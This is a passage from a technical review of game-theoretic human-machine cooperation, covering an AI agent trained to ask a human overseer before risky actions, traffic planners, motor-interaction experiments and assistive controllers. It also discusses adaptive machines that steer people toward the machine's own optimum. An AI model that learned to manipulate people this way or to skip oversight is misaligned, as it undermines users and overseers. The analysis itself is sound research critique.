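| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

(The appendix gives a mean of 99.2% for the first figure, but its ten runs average 99.4%. It also calls them the ten "successful" runs, without saying whether any others failed.)

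The average test reward rises from about −20 to 8.4. The paper's worked example values selective oversight of the smart lock at about 21, but this leaves out part of the interaction costs. If each joint intervention costs 6, as in the paper's own calculation for constant oversight, the value is between 10.5 and 12.6, which is closer to the test result. In this scenario, never asking would score −32 and always asking about −18.

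Early in training, both models already intervened in about 85% of risky states, probably because their instructions told them to do so when a task was ambiguous or risky. The pair was therefore never close to the unsafe equilibrium, in which the agent always plays and the human always trusts. At a typical risky decision, asking is worthwhile if the overseer responds more than about 10% of the time. Behaviour changed more in safe states, where the models initially intervened 40–50% of the time and learned to stop.

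The task is also easier than real oversight. The state description for the smart lock already includes the fact that the user gave no end time, so the models don't have to discover the omission. If the agent asks and the overseer responds, the game either continues safely or stops. The overseer never has to judge a proposed action or write a correction, and no tool runs.

The training algorithm reinforces each answer using only the reward from that step, not the total reward that follows. This works here because the penalty for a bad decision arrives immediately. But the models learn separate one-step decisions, so the experiment doesn't test the convergence theorem for long-run values in Markov potential games.

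### Traffic with human drivers

Fang and colleagues study a different kind of cooperation, in which people and automated systems drive separate cars. Their planner, called an adaptive potential game, coordinates the cars as they approach a bottleneck. Each car's utility includes its own progress and comfort, plus a safety term for every other car. This term is the difference between the times at which the two cars would reach the point where their paths cross.

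A potential is easy to find because the safety term has the same value for both cars in a pair. Adding up all the cars' individual terms and counting each pair's safety term once gives an exact potential. If a driver gives safety more or less weight than the others do, dividing that driver's utility by the weight gives a weighted potential. Fang and colleagues require only an ordinal potential.

This construction works because each driver controls only one car. In shared control, however, a driver and a lane-keeping system steer the same car, and each one's steering changes the errors the other is correcting.

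The planner estimates a human driver's preferences by predicting the driver's next action, comparing the prediction with what the driver does, and adjusting the estimate to reduce the difference. It also weights each car by its Shapley value, a measure of how much a participant contributes on average to the groups it could join.

In simulations, updating both sets of weights significantly increased the rate of successful cooperation. Fang and colleagues report that their planner gave better safety and efficiency than the methods they compared it with, whatever the share of automated cars. They also tested it in the field. They assume error-free position and speed data for every car within range.

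Estimating preferences improves on fixing them in advance, but a better prediction doesn't prove that the estimate is right. If a driver slows down for a pedestrian the planner can't detect, the planner may infer that the driver prefers large gaps and then predict the same caution at the next junction.

### Simulating the wrong human

In the takeover, vehicle-and-arm and oversight experiments, the simulated human follows the objective the designer wrote down. Such simulations can reveal mistakes in an algorithm, as the two values of $p$ in the takeover example do, and can show that a method works despite noise or that two learners converge. They can't show that people have the assumed objective, and a language model trained on the designer's reward provides no independent evidence that they do.

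However, simulations can show what happens if the assumption is wrong. Engineers could design the vehicle's controller for one operator and run it with another who cares much less about the arm. They could also train the tool-using agent with an attentive overseer, then switch to one who answers only half of its questions. At the smart lock's first risky decision, a violation has an 80% probability and causes a loss of 40. The agent would still be right to ask, but the expected loss from violations at that decision would rise from 0 to 16.

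## Experiments with human operators

Experiments need to show that real operators settle where a potential-game model predicts, and that controllers designed using a potential help them. In simple tasks, people often reach the predicted equilibrium unless the machine reacts quickly to their actions. The controllers tested so far clearly helped operators, but the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from using a potential.

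### Pairs linked by force

*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a movement task. Two players sat side by side, and each used the handle of a robot arm to push a cursor forward to a wide target bar. A simulated spring resisted each player's push. One end of the bar stood for cooperation and the other for defection, and the players' sideways positions together set the stiffness of both springs. The players didn't know this and had to learn from the forces they felt.

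The stiffness followed the prison terms in the prisoner's dilemma: 3 for each player if both cooperate, 7 for each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector while the other gets 10. With a target 10 cm away, players pushed against about 6 N if both cooperated and about 13 N if both defected.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials. They began each set at chance level and moved towards mutual defection, even though it more than doubled the force on both players. Eight other people played both roles at once, one with each hand, and learned to cooperate.

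With these numbers, defecting always lowers a player's own stiffness by 3 and raises the other's by 7. The game has an exact potential, which falls by 3 with each defection, and the increase of 7 belongs to the private term. The pairs reached the potential optimum and ignored the private terms, since neither player could influence their own. Someone using both hands feels both springs, so each defection adds 4 to the total stiffness and cooperating is better.

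This is good evidence that people respond to what their own movements change. It is weaker evidence on whether they anticipate what a partner will do, because defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the usual version of the game, with two discrete choices, people cooperate almost half the time. Braun and colleagues suggest that showing players the force on their partner might restore some of this cooperation.

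Their second task was a rope-pulling game. The players' hand movements add up to move a virtual mass to a target on the diagonal, but each player sees and controls only one coordinate of the mass. If both pull diagonally, each hand moves about 29% less than if each player pulls only in their own direction. But a player who switches to their own direction saves effort at the other's expense. Pairs tended towards the Nash equilibrium, in which each player pulls in their own direction, while people using both hands tended towards the diagonal. Individuals varied considerably in both groups.

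If each player's cost is the squared error in their own coordinate plus their own squared effort, this game has no exact potential. The second player's vertical pull changes how hard the first should pull vertically, but not the reverse. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* (2021) also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. These circular incentives rule out any kind of potential. Equilibrium play between people therefore supports game models in general, rather than potential games in particular.

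People also deviate systematically from the equilibrium. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* (2021) compares versions of the motor Prisoner's Dilemma that have the same Nash equilibrium but different incentives. Players' choices differed between versions, as expected if people choose better actions more often but not always. The size of an incentive therefore matters as well as its direction, which is a reason to prefer an exact or weighted potential to an ordinal one.

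In *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* (2019), pairs of people connected by a virtual spring had to pass through different points on the way to the same goal. Pairs with little information about each other tended to alternate between leading and following. Pairs with better information moved together, a strategy closer to the Nash equilibrium.

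### How a machine's learning rule changes the outcome

A machine can also learn during the task, and its learning rule can move the pair away from the potential optimum. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three online experiments with 20 people each. (Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.) Participants moved a cursor to choose a number $h$, and the height of a rectangle showed their current cost, which they had to keep as small as possible. They couldn't see the machine's number $m$. The two cost functions were

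$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125},\qquad c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm.$$

Multiplying the human's costs by 3 makes the two interaction terms equal. The game therefore has a weighted potential,

$$\Phi=\tfrac32h^2+\tfrac25h+\tfrac12m^2-hm,$$

which is lowest at the Nash equilibrium, $h=m=-0.2$.

In the first experiment, the machine moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its best response at every update. It stayed at −0.2 when $\alpha=0$ and immediately copied the human's number when $\alpha=1$. People's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate and close to $h=m=0.2$ at the fastest.

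The reason is that people learned how the machine would react. If the machine always copies the human, the human's cost is

$$c_H(h,h)=0.4h^2-0.16h+0.096,$$

which is lowest at 0.2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. If people had treated the machine's number as fixed whenever they adjusted their own, the machine's speed would not have changed the equilibrium.

The machine's adaptation counts as fast or slow relative to how quickly people explore. If the machine updates 60 times a second, it closes most of the gap to its best response in about six seconds at a rate of 0.003, and in about a twentieth of a second at a rate of 0.3.

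The other two experiments let the machine adjust a rule of the form $m=Lh+\ell$. In the second experiment, the machine changed the constant $\ell$ slightly, measured how people responded, and chose the best slope $L$ given that response. Repeating this should lead to consistent conjectures, where each party is right about how the other responds. The slopes moved significantly towards the predicted value of 1.35, but the change in people's actions was not statistically significant.

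In the third experiment, the machine tried slightly different slopes and moved towards those that lowered its own cost. The calculated end point of this process is a slope of 5/11. With that slope, the human's cost is lowest at $h=0$, where the machine's cost is zero. People's choices moved towards this point. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from its optimum, although its slopes differed from 5/11.

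| Predicted outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 | −0.04 |
| human leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |

The potential correctly identifies the Nash equilibrium, but people reached that equilibrium only when the machine adapted slowly or not at all. It is the worst of the four outcomes for the human, and even the machine's optimum is better for both parties. Still, a machine that can steer people to its own optimum without knowing their cost function is a concern when its objective is bad, and Chasnov and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may need limits.

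Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with actions in one or two dimensions and 30 people per version. Faster adaptation again moved people from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led one. Their costs fell, while the machine's stayed about the same.

Isa and colleagues also compared two displays. One showed only the current cost, as the size of a circle. The other added a grid of shaded dots showing the cost at nearby cursor positions, and this moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium. The dots are calculated with the machine's current action held fixed, so anyone who heads for the lightest dot is responding to the same cost changes that a potential function measures. In this game the extra information left the user worse off, because it hid the benefit of leading.

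In the lane game with continuous steering, the Nash equilibrium is still for the driver to steer 4 and the system to push back by 2, which leaves the car 20 cm from the centre. A driver who has learned that the system cancels half of every correction would do better to steer only 2.4. The system would then push back by 1.2, and the car would run 12 cm from the centre. The driver's cost would fall from 32 to 28.8 and the system's from 8 to about 2.9. The prediction that the driver steers 2.4 is probably more realistic, because a lane-keeping system reacts within a fraction of a second.

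Differential games with feedback strategies already allow for such reactions, but they treat the machine's rule as fixed. A machine that keeps changing its rule, as Varga's adaptive controller does, could again shift the joint behavior of the human and the machine.

The participants in these experiments had one displayed cost to minimise. Someone driving a car has to weigh comfort, safety and effort without a display, so the experiments provide better evidence about how people respond to a known cost than about what their costs are.

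### Which equilibrium people choose

Some laboratory games have several equilibria, which makes the potential optimum a real prediction. In a minimum-effort game, each of two players chooses an effort $x_i$ and receives

$$\min(x_1,x_2)-c\,x_i.$$

For any $c$ between 0 and 1, every pair of equal efforts is a Nash equilibrium, because extra effort by one player is wasted and less effort lowers the minimum. The exact potential is

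$$\Phi=\min(x_1,x_2)-c\,(x_1+x_2).$$

When the players choose the same effort $x$, the potential equals $(1-2c)x$, so it is largest at the highest effort if $c$ is below 1/2 and at the lowest effort if $c$ is above 1/2.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this in *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* (2005). Over repeated rounds, efforts rose when the effort cost $c$ was 0.25 and fell when it was 0.75, even though the set of Nash equilibria was the same in both cases. The potential therefore predicted the direction correctly. Not all players reached the extremes, which Goeree and Holt explain with a model of noisy choices.

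The result at $c=0.75$ is bad for the players, since each would gain 0.25 for every unit by which both raised their effort. A handover from human to machine has the same structure, but with only two levels of effort, so people might also fail to make some handovers that would benefit both parties.

Goeree and Holt's players faced changing human partners, whereas a driver uses the same car every day, and the car's response to a handover request is programmed. The designer can make that response predictable and tell the driver about it, which removes most of the coordination problem.

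### The road-maintenance vehicle

The most detailed test of a potential-based controller with people is the sixteen-person study by Varga and colleagues. Participants used a joystick to make a simulated hydraulic arm follow a red line on a screen, while the automation steered the vehicle at 1.2 m/s. None had used the simulator before. After about four minutes of practice, each person tried three controllers in random order, without being told which was which:

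- A non-cooperative controller kept the vehicle on its own path and ignored the arm.
- A full-information controller also measured the arm's error and moved the vehicle to help.
- A limited-information controller, designed through a near-potential game, estimated the arm's error from the joystick and steering inputs.

The tracking error is the root mean square distance of the arm from its line. The other rows are average answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

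| | Non-cooperative | Full information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's tracking error | 0.502 m | 0.327 m | 0.349 m |
| How well did I perform? | 4.94 | 7.50 | 6.75 |
| How intuitive was the support? | 4.00 | 7.81 | 7.21 |
| How useful was the support? | 3.50 | 7.81 | 7.00 |

The limited-information controller reduced the error by 30% compared with the non-cooperative one. The published p-value is 0.0071, below the study's corrected threshold of 0.01. Varga's dissertation reports each person's results, and all sixteen people had a lower average error with the limited-information controller. If the two controllers were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 65,536.

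Varga and colleagues also conclude that the limited-information controller performs as well as the full-information one, but their published test doesn't support this. An equivalence test must rule out a difference beyond a set margin in both directions, which requires both p-values to be below 0.05. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.43, and Varga and colleagues mistakenly treat these high values as evidence of equivalence.

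The dissertation corrects the mistake. With a margin of 5 cm, Varga obtains p-values of 0.006 and 0.0003, which do support equivalence. This analysis treats each person's two runs as independent, but averaging them first leads to the same conclusion. The error is then 1.1 cm higher on average with limited information (90% confidence interval −1.0 to 3.1 cm).

The average hides a difference between the two types of course:

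| Course | Non-cooperative | Full information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudden steps | 0.75 m | 0.54 m | 0.53 m |
| smoother V-shapes | 0.28 m | 0.14 m | 0.17 m |

On the smoother course, 13 of the 16 people had a larger error with limited information, and the average error was about a fifth higher, an increase of 3 cm. Whether the controllers are equivalent therefore depends on the task. An extra 3 cm may not matter for mowing a verge, but it could next to a crash barrier.

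The questionnaire results are similar. The controller with full information scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on every question. With a margin of two points, Varga's reanalysis finds equivalence for performance and intuitiveness, but not for usefulness. The participants were students and research assistants at the institute that developed the controllers, which may have influenced their answers. They didn't know which controller was active, but all of them could tell the non-cooperative one from the other two.

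The study shows that moving the vehicle in support of the arm helps, and that an arm sensor adds little in these tasks. It doesn't show that the potential helps. The full-information controller, designed without a potential, did slightly better, and the study didn't compare the potential-based controller with another that has no arm sensor. That other controller could have been the simplified estimate that uses only the gains of the full-information design, or the hand-tuned controller from the group's earlier work. Varga and colleagues report that their method makes the design faster and more accurate than manual tuning, but no participant compared the two.

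The study also did not test whether people played the predicted equilibrium. Varga found that people's trajectories with the two cooperative controllers differed more than in simulation, which he attributes to variation in how people behaved.

### Two further trials

Varga's dissertation describes two more experiments with the limited-information design. In the first, 14 people had to collect boxes with the arm and keep the vehicle on its path. They did this once with each automatic controller and once steering the vehicle themselves while operating the arm.

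| | Limited information | Non-cooperative | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes collected | 114.6 | 79.4 | 98.5 |
| Vehicle's distance from its path | 0.22 m | 0.07 m | 0.46 m |

Thirteen of the 14 operators collected more boxes with the limited-information controller than manually, and all 14 kept the vehicle closer to its path. The non-cooperative controller followed the path best, but operators collected fewer boxes with it than with the limited-information controller or manually, because some boxes were out of reach unless the vehicle moved aside.

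In the last experiment, a harvester unloaded grain into a wagon while the automation controlled the harvester's speed. Varga designed this controller using an ordinal potential. Of 17 participants, 15 provided usable data, and each finished faster on average with the cooperative controller than with one that ignored the unloading arm. The mean time fell 15%, from 204.9 to 174.2 seconds, and participants didn't rate the workload as worse. Again, the experiment didn't include a cooperative controller designed without a potential for comparison.

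Five professional operators also tried the box-collecting task. They thought such assistance could help them in their work, but they wanted to be able to override the steering, disliked the constant speed, and didn't want every sudden arm movement to move the vehicle. The objection about overriding matters for the theory as well as for safety. Participants were not allowed to touch the steering wheel while the automation was driving, so the experiment did not show how people and the controller would behave if both could steer.

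### Game-based assistance without a potential

In *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Musić and Hirche test a game-based controller that keeps the two objectives separate. A person follows a moving target using a force-feedback device, while the robot estimates the person's control gains and calculates its own from the equilibrium equations. Tracking improved compared with manual control, and the robot's gains settled to constant values, which Musić and Hirche interpret as reaching an equilibrium. But constant gains show only that the robot's estimate of the person's behaviour had settled, which would also happen if the person steered consistently but badly.

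*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible controller on 30 people wearing a robotic wrist exoskeleton. Participants moved their wrist to keep a disk inside a track that slid across a screen. The controller estimates a person's cost function from recent movements, solves the game over a short planning horizon, applies only the first command, and then repeats the process.

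The robot has a setting that ranges from 0, where it mainly saves its own effort, to 1, where it mainly saves the person's. Hafs and colleagues report that the interaction remained stable and reduced human effort, that the controller identified consistent differences between individuals, and that changing the setting changed how people behaved.

This last result agrees with the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, in which people also adapted to the machine's strategy. A therapist could use this adaptation to make a patient work harder as they recover, but an engineer who measures the human's cost function only once faces the chicken-and-egg problem that Varga described.
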